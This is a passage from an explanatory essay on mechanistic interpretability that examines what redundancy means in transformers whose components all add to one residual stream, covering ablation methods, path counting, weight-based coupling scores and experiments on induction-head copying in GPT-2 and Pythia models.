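# Redundancy in transformers: what it means when all components share one residual stream

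## The residual stream and the ordinary meanings of redundancy

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It has a hundred or more computing parts, often over a thousand, arranged in layers. In everyday speech, a part is redundant if the machine would run as well without it, usually because another part can do its work. This idea is easy to apply to an aircraft or a telephone network, where an engineer can point to the spare pump or the second cable. It is harder to apply to a transformer, which has no separate connections between parts. Each part adds its output to one shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and each later part takes its input from the running total.

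The meaning of "redundancy" matters in practice because researchers learn what a part does largely by removing it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, look for circuits, which are small sets of parts and connections responsible for one behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. They say this is partly because many behaviours depend on "multiple redundant pathways". The idea of a pathway comes from wired systems, and how well it applies to a transformer depends on how the transformer's parts are connected.

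### From text to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, divide the computation into three phases. First, the embedding turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates those vectors. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

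Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's. It compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position up to and including the current one, and uses the matches to weight those positions. The head then takes a weighted average of "value" vectors from those positions and multiplies the result by an output matrix. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by an input matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies these by an output matrix. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as its input vector has numbers.

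### The stream as a sum

Neither sort of component replaces the vector it has read. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this the centre of a way of describing transformers that most later interpretability work has adopted. In their description the residual stream is a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. To "read" is to take in the stream through a matrix, and to "write" is to add a vector to it. At token position $t$, after $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the stream is

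$$x_t^{L} = e_t + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_t^{\,l,h} + m_t^{\,l}\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding, $a_t^{\,l,h}$ is the write of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_t^{\,l}$ is the write of that layer's MLP.

Textbooks usually stack the results of a layer's heads end to end and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives exactly the same answer as splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products, so every head can have its own term in the sum.

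The number of terms depends on what counts as a part. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small enough to study in detail, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a stream 768 numbers wide. Its 144 heads and 12 MLP layers each write to the stream, so the final stream at each position is the embedding plus 156 writes. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses a model of the same dimensions but treats each MLP neuron and each channel of a head as a component, since each multiplies one fixed vector by one number. With 3,072 neurons per MLP layer and 64 channels per head, this splits the same 156 writes into 46,080 terms without changing their total.

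Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers per position. If the embedding is (1, 0), a head writes (2, 1) and an MLP layer writes (−1, 1), the stream becomes their sum, (2, 2). The sum would also be (2, 2) if the head had written (0, 1) and the MLP layer (1, 1), so later components would read the same vector at that position in both cases.

The equation is exact, but removing one term changes later terms. Every component after the first layer reads the stream before writing to it, so its output depends on what earlier components wrote. The heads within a layer are an exception, since they run in parallel and cannot read one another's writes. In GPT-2, the MLP layer reads the stream after the heads of its own layer have written to it. In the Pythia models, as Oskin notes, the heads and the MLP layer of a layer read the same input.

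Each token position has its own sum. A five-token prompt has five streams, and an MLP layer at the fifth position has no access to the other four. Only attention heads move information between streams. In the prompt "The capital of France is", information computed at "France" can reach the prediction only if an attention head at a later position reads it.

### What follows from adding

Elhage and colleagues point out that components read from and write to the residual stream linearly, apart from normalisation (discussed below). Each component takes in the stream through one matrix and adds to it through another, with any nonlinear work happening in between. Multiplying one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix therefore gives the strength of an implied connection between them, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights.

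The stream also has no privileged basis. If someone rotated the whole vector space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. A signal therefore occupies a direction in the space, which may involve all 768 numbers, and an individual number, such as the 212th, has no special role. Rotating the space of MLP neurons would change the computation, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

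Finally, a write persists because no layer clears the stream. What a head adds in layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 12 unless a component in between has written its negative, which is known as erasure. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) notes in its summary of the framework, any component's output can therefore influence any later component, even in a non-adjacent layer. Addition does not guarantee that a signal arrives intact, however, and how much survives has to be measured. In the GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained, a write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time the unembedding read the stream, compared with up to eight tenths for a write in the last third of the layers.

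One operation complicates the picture of plain addition. Before each component reads, and again before the unembedding, modern transformers apply layer normalisation: they subtract the average of the vector's numbers, divide by their standard deviation, multiply each by a learned constant and add another. The stream itself stays as it was, and the reader gets a rescaled copy. Many models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the averaging and the added constant:

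$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the width of the stream and $G$ holds the learned constants. Elhage and colleagues show that everything in layer normalisation except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. The division cannot be folded in because the divisor depends on the whole stream.

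Suppose one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), with nothing else in the stream and no learned constants. The stream is (3, 4), σ is about 3.54, and a reader receives roughly (0.85, 1.13). Without the second write, the stream is (3, 0), σ falls to about 2.12, and the reader receives roughly (1.41, 0). The first component's write hasn't changed, but the reader receives it two thirds larger. Interpretability papers usually leave normalisation out of their equations. This does little harm when describing a single run, but it does more when comparing runs with and without a component.

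### Taking a component out

Researchers make that comparison by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something else and seeing what changes. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a gate that multiplies each component's output by one or zero before it joins the stream, leaving the component's weights unchanged. Setting the gate to zero changes the stream itself, so it removes the component's influence on all later layers as well as its own contribution to the logits.

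*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares replacing a component's output with zero to several alternatives, two of which are widely used. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over many inputs. Resample ablation inserts the component's output from another input, and averages the results over many such inputs. Consider a head that writes an amount of 10 along some direction on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, and take an input where it writes 10. Zero ablation removes the whole amount. Mean ablation leaves 5, a value the head never produces. Resample ablation inserts sometimes 10 and sometimes 0, so later components always receive a value that the head does produce. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled choice for that reason, and note that zeros are usually outside the range of what the network has encountered.

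The choice of ablation method can change the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, treats a head's output as an average plus a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In a pilot on competition mathematics, mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another, so the study relied on zero ablation and interpreted a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal". Li and Subramani, however, repeated their circuit experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation and reached the same conclusions. A claim that a model can do without a component is therefore incomplete without a description of what replaced it.

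It also has to name which change was measured. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every later component reacts to the altered stream. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep the outputs they had in the normal run, so that only the ablated write differs. For the logits the direct effect has a simple form. If $a$ is the original write, $\tilde{a}$ its replacement and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, McGrath and colleagues obtain

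$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{\tilde{a} - a}{\sigma}\,G\,W_U,$$

provided that σ, the scale in the final normalisation, also keeps its normal value. One takes the difference between the two writes and runs it through the unembedding. Only a component at the position where the model makes its prediction can have a direct effect, since anything written elsewhere must pass through at least one more attention head.

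A component's direct and total effects can differ greatly. A component in an early layer may write nothing that the unembedding responds to but still supply what a dozen later components depend on, so its direct effect is close to zero and its total effect is large. McGrath and colleagues measured this pattern in the early layers of a model with seven billion parameters. The direct effect can also be the larger of the two. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and when a researcher ablates it, a later head raises its own contribution by 1.5. The direct effect is −2 and the total effect is −0.5. This compensation is called self-repair. Judged by its total effect, the first head is nearly redundant, even though it added 2 to the logit in the normal run.

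### Four ordinary notions of redundancy

The word "redundancy" already had several meanings before researchers applied it to transformers, and each relies on an assumption about how a system is built.

In reliability engineering, redundancy means spare copies. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues, 2010), a paper on the immune system, gives the example of a twin-engine boat. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, defines this sort of redundancy as the presence of identical components with identical functions, and adds that a spare can also raise output when demand rises. Spares are appealing because one can calculate the risk of losing them all. If each engine fails on one trip in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in ten thousand. This calculation assumes that the two engines can be told apart, that they fail separately, and that if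 one fails, the other runs exactly as before.

A town with two bridges over its river has another kind of redundancy, even if the bridges are nothing alike. If one closes, traffic takes the other, so this redundancy depends on the number of routes that share no stretch of road. Network analysts generalise this by drawing a system as points joined by links and counting how many links must be cut to disconnect two points. Circuit researchers draw transformers in the same way. In the graphs that Li and Subramani describe, a link joins two components if the output of one can contribute to the input of the other. Counting routes means assuming that each link carries its own traffic, that closing one leaves the others unchanged, and that whatever arrives is equally useful whichever route it takes. Even in biology, where the links are often real physical contacts, Tieri and colleagues warn that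 network diagrams do not easily capture differences in what the points do and what the links carry.

In coding, redundancy is a property of the message and, as Whitacre notes, serves to reduce errors in transmission. For example, someone might dictate a telephone number three times over a bad line. If the line garbles a given digit one time in ten, and the listener accepts any version heard at least twice, the chance that two or more of the three copies of that digit are wrong is 2.8 per cent. This works over a single telephone, but the copies must arrive one by one, with independent errors, so that the listener can compare them. If three voices spoke the number at the same moment, it would be louder, but the listener would have no separate copies to compare.

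The fourth notion comes from biology, where structurally different elements can perform the same function. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected examples of this under the name degeneracy. Different DNA sequences encode the same protein, and different chains of chemical reactions yield the same product. Tieri and colleagues again use a boat as their everyday example. Sails and oars have no parts in common, yet either will move the boat, though sails are useless in a calm. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, use this dependence on conditions to distinguish degenerate components, which respond alike under some conditions but not others, from pure spares, which always respond alike. They also note that other authors have called degeneracy "functional redundancy" or "partial redundancy", which is one source of the confusion around the word "redundancy".

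Of the four, degeneracy looks the most promising for transformers because it does not require the parts to be alike. Elhage and colleagues already caution that an attention head may give some token no weight only because another head attends to that token and plays the same role. But to establish degeneracy, an observer must describe the function without mentioning the structure that performs it, check that each structure performs it alone, and state the conditions under which it does so.

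A transformer partly fits these notions of redundancy. Its components are separate mechanisms, each with its own weights, and a researcher can switch one off without switching off the others. But their outputs are added into one vector in the residual stream before later components read them, whereas two engines can drive separate shafts and two bridges can carry separate roads. Normalisation also lets each output change the scale at which later components receive the other. Can a component still have a spare, a second route, a second copy or a different means to the same end when later components receive only the sum?

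## Alternative paths, and why counting them fails

Of the four ordinary notions of redundancy, a second route is the easiest to quantify. A network consists of points, called nodes, and links between them, called edges. Two paths from a start to a destination are disjoint if they share no edges or, on a stricter definition, no nodes between the start and the destination. A cut is a set of edges or nodes whose removal leaves no path. In 1927 Karl Menger proved that the largest number of disjoint paths always equals the size of the smallest cut. For example, if three routes from a village to a hospital share no stretch of road, closing two roads cannot cut the village off from the hospital. Conversely, if closing two roads is enough to cut it off, there are at most two separate routes, even if the map appears to show more.

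Menger's theorem concerns only the shape of a network. As with the boat's two engines, reliability also depends on whether the routes fail independently. If they do, two routes that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in a hundred. Suppose instead that each route still fails one time in ten, but half of those failures come from floods that close both routes. Both then fail together about one time in nineteen, roughly five times as often, although the network has the same shape.

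### Two drawings of one model

To apply this to a transformer, we first have to draw the transformer as a graph. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) use the components as nodes and draw an edge from each component to every later one, even many layers away. They acknowledge that this is partly a choice. The connections must be faithful to the model's computation, but the computation doesn't determine what counts as a connection. When the model runs, it keeps only a running total of the components' outputs and doesn't handle these connections one by one.

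In GPT-2 small, this drawing has an edge from the embedding to each of the 156 heads and MLP layers, an edge from each of those to the output, and one edge straight from the embedding to the output. That makes 157 disjoint paths, so by Menger's theorem, separating the embedding from the output would require cutting at least 157 edges.

The number of paths that may overlap is far larger. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, worked it out for residual networks, a type of image-recognition network that also adds each block's output to its input. With two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an input $y_0$, the output is

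$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

A path can use or skip each block, so two blocks give four paths: through neither, the first, the second, or both. Each additional block doubles the number. GPT-2 small has 24 such blocks (12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers), so it has $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216 paths. If we count each head separately, a path has 13 options at each attention layer (one of 12 heads, or none) and two at each MLP layer, which raises the total to about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$.

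In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) draw the model a second way, with each node representing the stream's vector at one token position after one sublayer. The edges are the components, which carry vectors into a node, and the residual connection, which passes the existing vector on unchanged. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of graph in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and an input of 100 tokens, they count 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges.

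The embeddings account for 100 nodes and each of the first 31 layers for 200, but the last layer has only two, because nothing it computes at the other positions can reach the prediction. Every path from every token therefore runs through those two nodes. Removing either one cuts every path, so by Menger's theorem, only one path is possible if paths can't share intermediate nodes. Two are possible if paths can share nodes but not edges, because both the last MLP layer and the residual connection join the last two nodes.

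GPT-2 small thus has 157 separate routes in one graph and one or two in the other. The theorem holds in both, but neither number measures how many components the model can lose. The first graph wrongly gives each write its own path to the output. The second treats the stream as a part that might break, although it does no processing.

The single node does limit how much can get through. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that some different inputs produce final vectors too close together for a computer's rounded numbers to separate. In Gemma 7B, a Google model, the difference between the final vectors for two strings of repeated digits had nearly shrunk to that limit at about 50 digits, despite the many paths into each vector.

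### What the paths have in common

Of the 16,777,216 paths, a set in which no two share a sublayer can have at most 25 members. One such set contains the 24 paths that each go through a single sublayer and the direct path that skips them all. Two paths picked at random share six sublayers on average.

Even those 25 paths are not independent. In the equation for two blocks, the second block receives the sum $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ as one input. Suppose the stream holds a single number, the embedding is 2, the first block adds 2, and the second block outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't. The second block then receives 4 and outputs 1. With only the embedding or only the first block's write, it would receive 2 and output 0, so the output of 1 can't be attributed to either path alone.

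Under strict conditions, each path does make a separate contribution to the output. Elhage and colleagues take a transformer without MLP layers, ignore normalisation, record how much attention each head pays to each position, and hold those amounts fixed. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens and equal an exact sum with one term per path. With two layers of 12 heads, the sum has 169 terms: one for the direct path, 24 for paths through one head, and 144 for paths through a head in each layer. Two-head paths are the most numerous, yet when Elhage and colleagues removed all of them at once from a small two-layer model, its prediction error changed little.

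Veit and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a residual network with 54 blocks. More than 95 per cent of its paths run through 19 to 35 blocks, but most of the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, came through paths of roughly 5 to 17 blocks, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total. A path's gradient is not the same as its contribution to the output, but this is still a reason not to count every path equally.

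In a complete transformer, the paths also depend on one another through the stream. All writes occupy the same dimensions, as Wang (2026) notes in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, and there are far more writers than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. Because of normalisation, closing one path also changes the strength of every other path's signal. A later component applies the same input matrix to the total, so it can favour one path's signal over another's only if the two signals point in different directions.

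These common dependencies can make many routes fail together, like the flood in the road example. If 157 routes each failed independently one time in ten, they would all fail together one time in $10^{157}$, but nothing about a transformer justifies assuming that independence.

In a plain feedforward network, which has no connections that skip a layer, each layer replaces the vector it receives. Three layers compute $f_3(f_2(f_1(y_0)))$, so everything must pass through every layer. When Veit and colleagues deleted any single layer of VGG, an image-recognition network of this kind, its accuracy fell to chance, while deleting a block from a residual network usually had no noticeable effect. They attribute this to the number of paths, since the deletion destroys VGG's only path but leaves a residual network with half of its paths.

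That explanation is incomplete. Deleting any block halves the number of paths, so the count cannot explain why deleting some blocks, such as those that reduce the image's resolution, did more damage than deleting others. The count also depends on whether one traces paths through layers or through individual neurons. Veit and colleagues point out that even a plain network has many paths if one traces them through neurons. A network with three layers of 100 neurons has one path if one counts by layer and a million if one counts by neuron.

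Unlike a network without skip connections, a residual network still passes a vector forward when a block is missing. That vector is the missing block's input, without whatever the block would have added. The model may be able to do without that addition, but the skip connection doesn't supply it by another route.

### Weighting and testing the edges

A defender of graphs could reply that we should weight each edge by how much it carries instead of counting all edges equally. Some researchers, such as Wang, estimate an edge's strength from the model's weights alone, while others use the vectors from an actual run. Ferrando and Voita weight each edge by how close its vector is to the sum at the node where it arrives. Kervadec and colleagues use the size of each vector relative to the others entering the same node. They start at the last token's final vector and repeatedly add the heaviest available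 edge.

Kervadec and colleagues applied this to ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. About 0.1 per cent of the edges were enough to recover a model's most likely next token, and 1 per cent recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability it assigned. In the graph with five million edges, that would be about 5,000 and 50,000 edges. This is good evidence that a small part of the graph can produce a rough version of the prediction. The remaining 99 per cent of edges refine the probabilities, so the result doesn't show that they are redundant. It also doesn't show whether a different 1 per cent would have worked as well, which matters when looking for alternative routes.

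Conmy and colleagues instead test edges by intervention. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal along each edge with the signal from a prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour under study, and deletes the edge if the output probabilities barely change. For one behaviour, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

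Such a test provides evidence about causes, which a path count does not. But in one experiment, the result depended on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. Interchangeable edges could cause this, because the first one tested seems unnecessary, and removing it makes the second essential. The final graph would then show one route where the intact model had two.

The results also depend on the weighting method. Li and Subramani used two methods to find the most important components, or circuit, for each of six tasks. On an overlap scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task scored only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. With that method, removing another task's circuit also lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Weighted and tested graphs are therefore useful for showing influence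 for a given task and method, but counting their paths still doesn't measure redundancy.

### Routes through different token positions

The network view works best between token positions, where attention heads are the only links. In the prompt "The capital of France is", information from "capital" can reach "is" either directly or through "of" or "France". These three routes share no intermediate position, and a researcher can close any of them by preventing one position from attending to another.

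Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". When they stopped the last position from attending to the words that name the subject, in a band of middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's original answer fell by up to 60 per cent. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also blocks several neighbouring layers at once, because information may get around a single blocked layer through the residual connections.

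Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, compared the routes by which irrelevant images disrupt Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly when it saw only the relevant image, but not reliably when the prompt also contained five irrelevant ones. They blocked different routes out of the irrelevant images in nine middle layers. Blocking only the direct route to the position where the model answers repaired 3 per cent of the failures. Blocking the routes into the question's text tokens repaired 47 per cent, and blocking every route repaired 56 per cent. An unweighted graph would include both the direct route and the indirect one through the question, but would not show that most of the disruption came through the indirect one.

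Routes between positions are easier to separate than routes within one stream, but they still interact. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, distinguish the direct path between two tokens from the indirect paths through the tokens between them. The later token can control how much it attends to the earlier one, but it cannot isolate what the earlier token has already passed to those in between, because that information is mixed into their streams. Blocking attention to one position also changes the weights on the others, because a head's attention weights must add up to one. If a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

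Path counts can still help explain behaviour if the paths are weighted. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how strongly an input token can affect the final vector, and this limit grows with the sum of the weighted paths between the two. With a five-token prompt and a 12-layer model, 1,365 such paths lead from the first token to the last position, but only one leads there from the last token. Barbero and colleagues use this difference to explain why Google's Gemini 1.5 copied a digit more reliably from the start of a long string than from the end. However, their derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input and each normalisation as a constant, so it leaves out two of the ways that closing one path alters the others.

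## Channels as directions, and what broadcast means

Two components in a transformer are connected if the directions that one writes overlap with the directions that the other reads. This overlap depends only on the model's weights, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model. Leaving out normalisation, a reader with input matrix $R$ receives

$$R\,x = R\,e + \sum_i R\,W_i\,z_i,$$

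where $e$ is the embedding, $W_i$ is the output matrix of writer $i$, and $z_i$ holds the numbers which that writer has computed on this run, such as the activations of an MLP layer's neurons. The product $R\,W_i$ contains the virtual weights between the two components. If it is zero, nothing that writer $i$ adds to the stream can reach this reader directly, however large the write is. Otherwise, the amount that arrives depends on $z_i$, which changes from input to input.

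Suppose a neuron writes along (3, 4). A later neuron that reads along (4, −3) receives 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the write has no effect on it. A neuron that reads along (4, 3) receives 24.

A head in GPT-2 small can read and write in at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions at a time. Two heads can therefore easily use separate subspaces and never interact, as Elhage and colleagues point out. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and only twelve could each have 64 dimensions to themselves.

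An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, because the later head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values. If the earlier head's output enters the queries or keys, it changes which positions the later head attends to. If it enters the values, it changes what the later head copies from those positions.

### Scoring the match

The size of $RW$ is a poor way to compare pairs because it grows with the size of either matrix. Elhage and colleagues therefore divided it by the sizes of both. Wang extends their score from pairs of heads to any writer and reader, and calls it the coupling coefficient:

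$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ runs from 0 to 1. If the writer and the reader each use a single direction, it is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring the sign. If they use several, $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\,q_l\,\cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

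The weight $p_k$ is the share of the reader's sensitivity along its $k$-th direction, $q_l$ is the share of the writer's strength along its $l$-th direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between those two directions.

Suppose a writer in a two-dimensional stream uses only the direction (1, 0). $C^2$ is 1 if the reader also uses only (1, 0), 0 if it uses only (0, 1), and 0.5 if it uses only the diagonal between them. If the reader instead multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 1, the squares of these multipliers are 4 and 1, so four fifths of its sensitivity lies along the first direction and $C^2$ is 0.8.

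Some overlap occurs by chance. The squared cosines between any direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so each squared cosine averages $1/d$, and so does a weighted average of them. Therefore $E[C^2] = 1/d$ for any pair of matrices if we rotate one of them at random. In two dimensions this is 0.5. In GPT-2 small it is 1/768, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

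The coefficient measures how selective a match is, not how much gets through. If a writer and a reader in the two-dimensional stream both used the two directions equally, the reader would receive every write in full, yet $C^2$ would be 0.5, the chance level. Wang wants this result because such a pair shows no preference for any direction, but it means a chance-level score doesn't prove that two components are disconnected.

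### Narrow channels between heads

Elhage and colleagues applied their score to small models without MLP layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that the score was too noisy to use in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads that earlier work had shown to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They solved this by splitting each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simpler ones.

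The main example was a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A "mover" head copies a name from the prompt, and four earlier "inhibition" heads reduce its attention to the name that appears twice. In one inhibition head, one of 64 parts matched the mover head far better than the rest, scoring five standard deviations above their average. The signal between these heads therefore occupies roughly one dimension of the stream. A related channel, from a head that detects repeated names to the inhibition heads, occupies two dimensions.

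Merullo and colleagues could also control the one-dimensional signal. When they replaced an inhibition head's output with a point on the relevant line, their choice of point determined whether the mover head attended less to the first name or the second, regardless of what the names were. They found no comparably narrow channel for a connection through keys, so channels may not be narrow in general.

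A one-dimensional channel between two known heads is the closest thing to a dedicated connection in this evidence, but the signal has other routes. Merullo and colleagues deleted the best-matching part of one inhibition head at a time, leaving the other three writing to the same mover head, and measured the gap between that mover head's attention to "Mary" and to "John". The gap generally shrank by only 7 to 14 per cent, and for one of the four inhibition heads the deletion had little effect.

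### A map of every pair

Merullo and colleagues started from a behaviour that others had already explained. Wang instead calculated $C$ for every possible writer-reader pair, including those with individual neurons, the embedding or the unembedding, in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small alone has 633 million pairs.

Wang compared each score between heads with the range that random rotations would produce. In an untrained copy of GPT-2 small, about 4 per cent of head pairs score more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with 70 to 89 per cent in the seven trained models. Some of these pairs are aligned, while others overlap less than random matrices would. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of connections through keys are aligned and 34 per cent overlap less than chance, compared with 25 per cent and 65 per cent of connections through values.

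Avoidance appears later in training than alignment. After 1,000 training steps, 61 per cent of key connections in Pythia-160m, a small model, were above chance and none were below. By the end of training, 27 per cent were below. Wang leaves open why avoidance is so common among values. One effect is to keep signals apart, because one component writes in directions to which another is nearly insensitive.

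Nearly half of GPT-2 small's head connections are above chance, so Wang used a stricter test for the map, keeping only connections that stand out from others of the same type and distance. A strict test also makes sense because some overlaps, known as interference weights, are accidents of crowding many directions into one space. The test left 1,051 of 28,512 connections, and the typical connection in the map spans five layers.

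Most heads in the first two layers are what Wang calls broadcasting heads, meaning that many later heads read what they write. However, heads in the first layer align strongly with heads in the last two layers and with the unembedding, but tend to align weakly with heads in the next seven layers.

The map shows which components could affect each other, which Wang calls "potential connectivity, not traffic". Only running the model can show which ones do.

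### Removing heads and removing directions

Wang tested the map on a form of copying called induction. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. The induction head depends on an earlier previous-token head, which writes the identity of the preceding token at each position. The induction head's keys use this information.

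The test prompts contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Nobody can predict random tokens the first time, so the fall in prediction error on the repeat measures copying alone. Wang measured error in nats, and each additional nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7 on average.

A clustering algorithm divided the map of GPT-2 small into five communities of heads. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's known induction heads, even though the algorithm had used only the weights. Wang then froze different sets of these heads at their average output.

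| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Copying lost | Extra error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 nats |
| One previous-token head | 1.9% | 0.03 nats |
| The other 24 heads in the community | 13.5% | 0.21 nats |
| The previous-token head and the other 24 | 72.9% | 0.31 nats |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% | 0.51 nats |

Random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically accounted for 1.9 per cent of copying, and never more than 4.9 per cent. The community therefore contains most of the copying machinery, and the five known heads are only part of that machinery.

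Wang concludes that the other 25 heads hold redundant machinery that studies of single heads miss. The losses certainly overlap, since the separate losses of 60.8 and 72.9 per cent add up to much more than 94.7. But the 25 heads are not necessarily spare copiers. Some of them, including the previous-token head, supply what the induction heads read, so freezing them may just disable the induction heads.

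Better evidence of replacement comes from within the 25. Freezing the previous-token head causes a drop of 1.9 per cent and freezing the other 24 causes a drop of 13.5 per cent, but freezing all 25 causes a drop of 72.9 per cent. This suggests that the previous-token head and the other 24 can each compensate for much of the loss of the other.

The contrast is even sharper in GPT-2 medium, where the five strongest induction heads account for 4.7 per cent of copying and a community of 47 heads accounts for 93.4 per cent. The evidence is weaker in some of the other models. In Pythia-2.8B the community includes 443 of 1,024 heads, too many to call a small circuit. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets of heads from the same layers destroyed nearly as much copying as ablating the community did.

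Wang also removed directions instead of heads. Wang scored directions by their total coupling with all the heads, the embedding and the unembedding, then selected from the top ten the two most strongly coupled to position information relative to token information. Wang deleted these two directions from the stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in Pythia-6.9B, before every layer and before the unembedding. This reduced copying by 82 to 96 per cent in six models, while deleting two random directions typically reduced it by 3 per cent or less.

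However, the deletion also raised the error on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. At the low end, the probability of the right token fell by a factor of nearly 4, and at the high end by about 16,000. For comparison, guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives an error of 10.8 nats. The error of the three Pythia models rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats, so they had lost most of their ability to predict text, and it is no surprise that they could no longer copy. The result is more informative for the three GPT-2 models, whose error rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats.

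Copying also needs directions other than these two. In Pythia-2.8B, Wang tried three other pairs, chosen by other methods, that mostly point elsewhere. Deleting any one of these pairs destroyed 78 to 88 per cent of copying, compared with 86 per cent for Wang's own pair. A direction can therefore be essential to copying even if it isn't a channel used by only two components. Deleting it changes the input to every later component, so removing just a few dimensions can affect hundreds of heads.

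### Availability and uptake

"Broadcast" can mean two things in a transformer. In the weaker sense, every write to the residual stream is a broadcast, because all later components can read it. In GPT-2 small, a write by a head in the third layer can be read by 118 later heads and MLP layers, as well as by the unembedding. In the stronger sense, a write is a broadcast only if many of these components use it.

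The architecture makes a signal in the residual stream equally available to all heads in a layer. Whether a component uses it depends first on the component's weights, which the coupling coefficient summarises, and then on the input. For a given input, a head with strongly matching weights may attend to a different position, and a neuron may receive the signal but stay inactive.

This distinction matters for redundancy because a component can replace an earlier source of the same information only if it writes in a direction that the component using that information reads from, not just anywhere in the stream.

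### Directions that many components read

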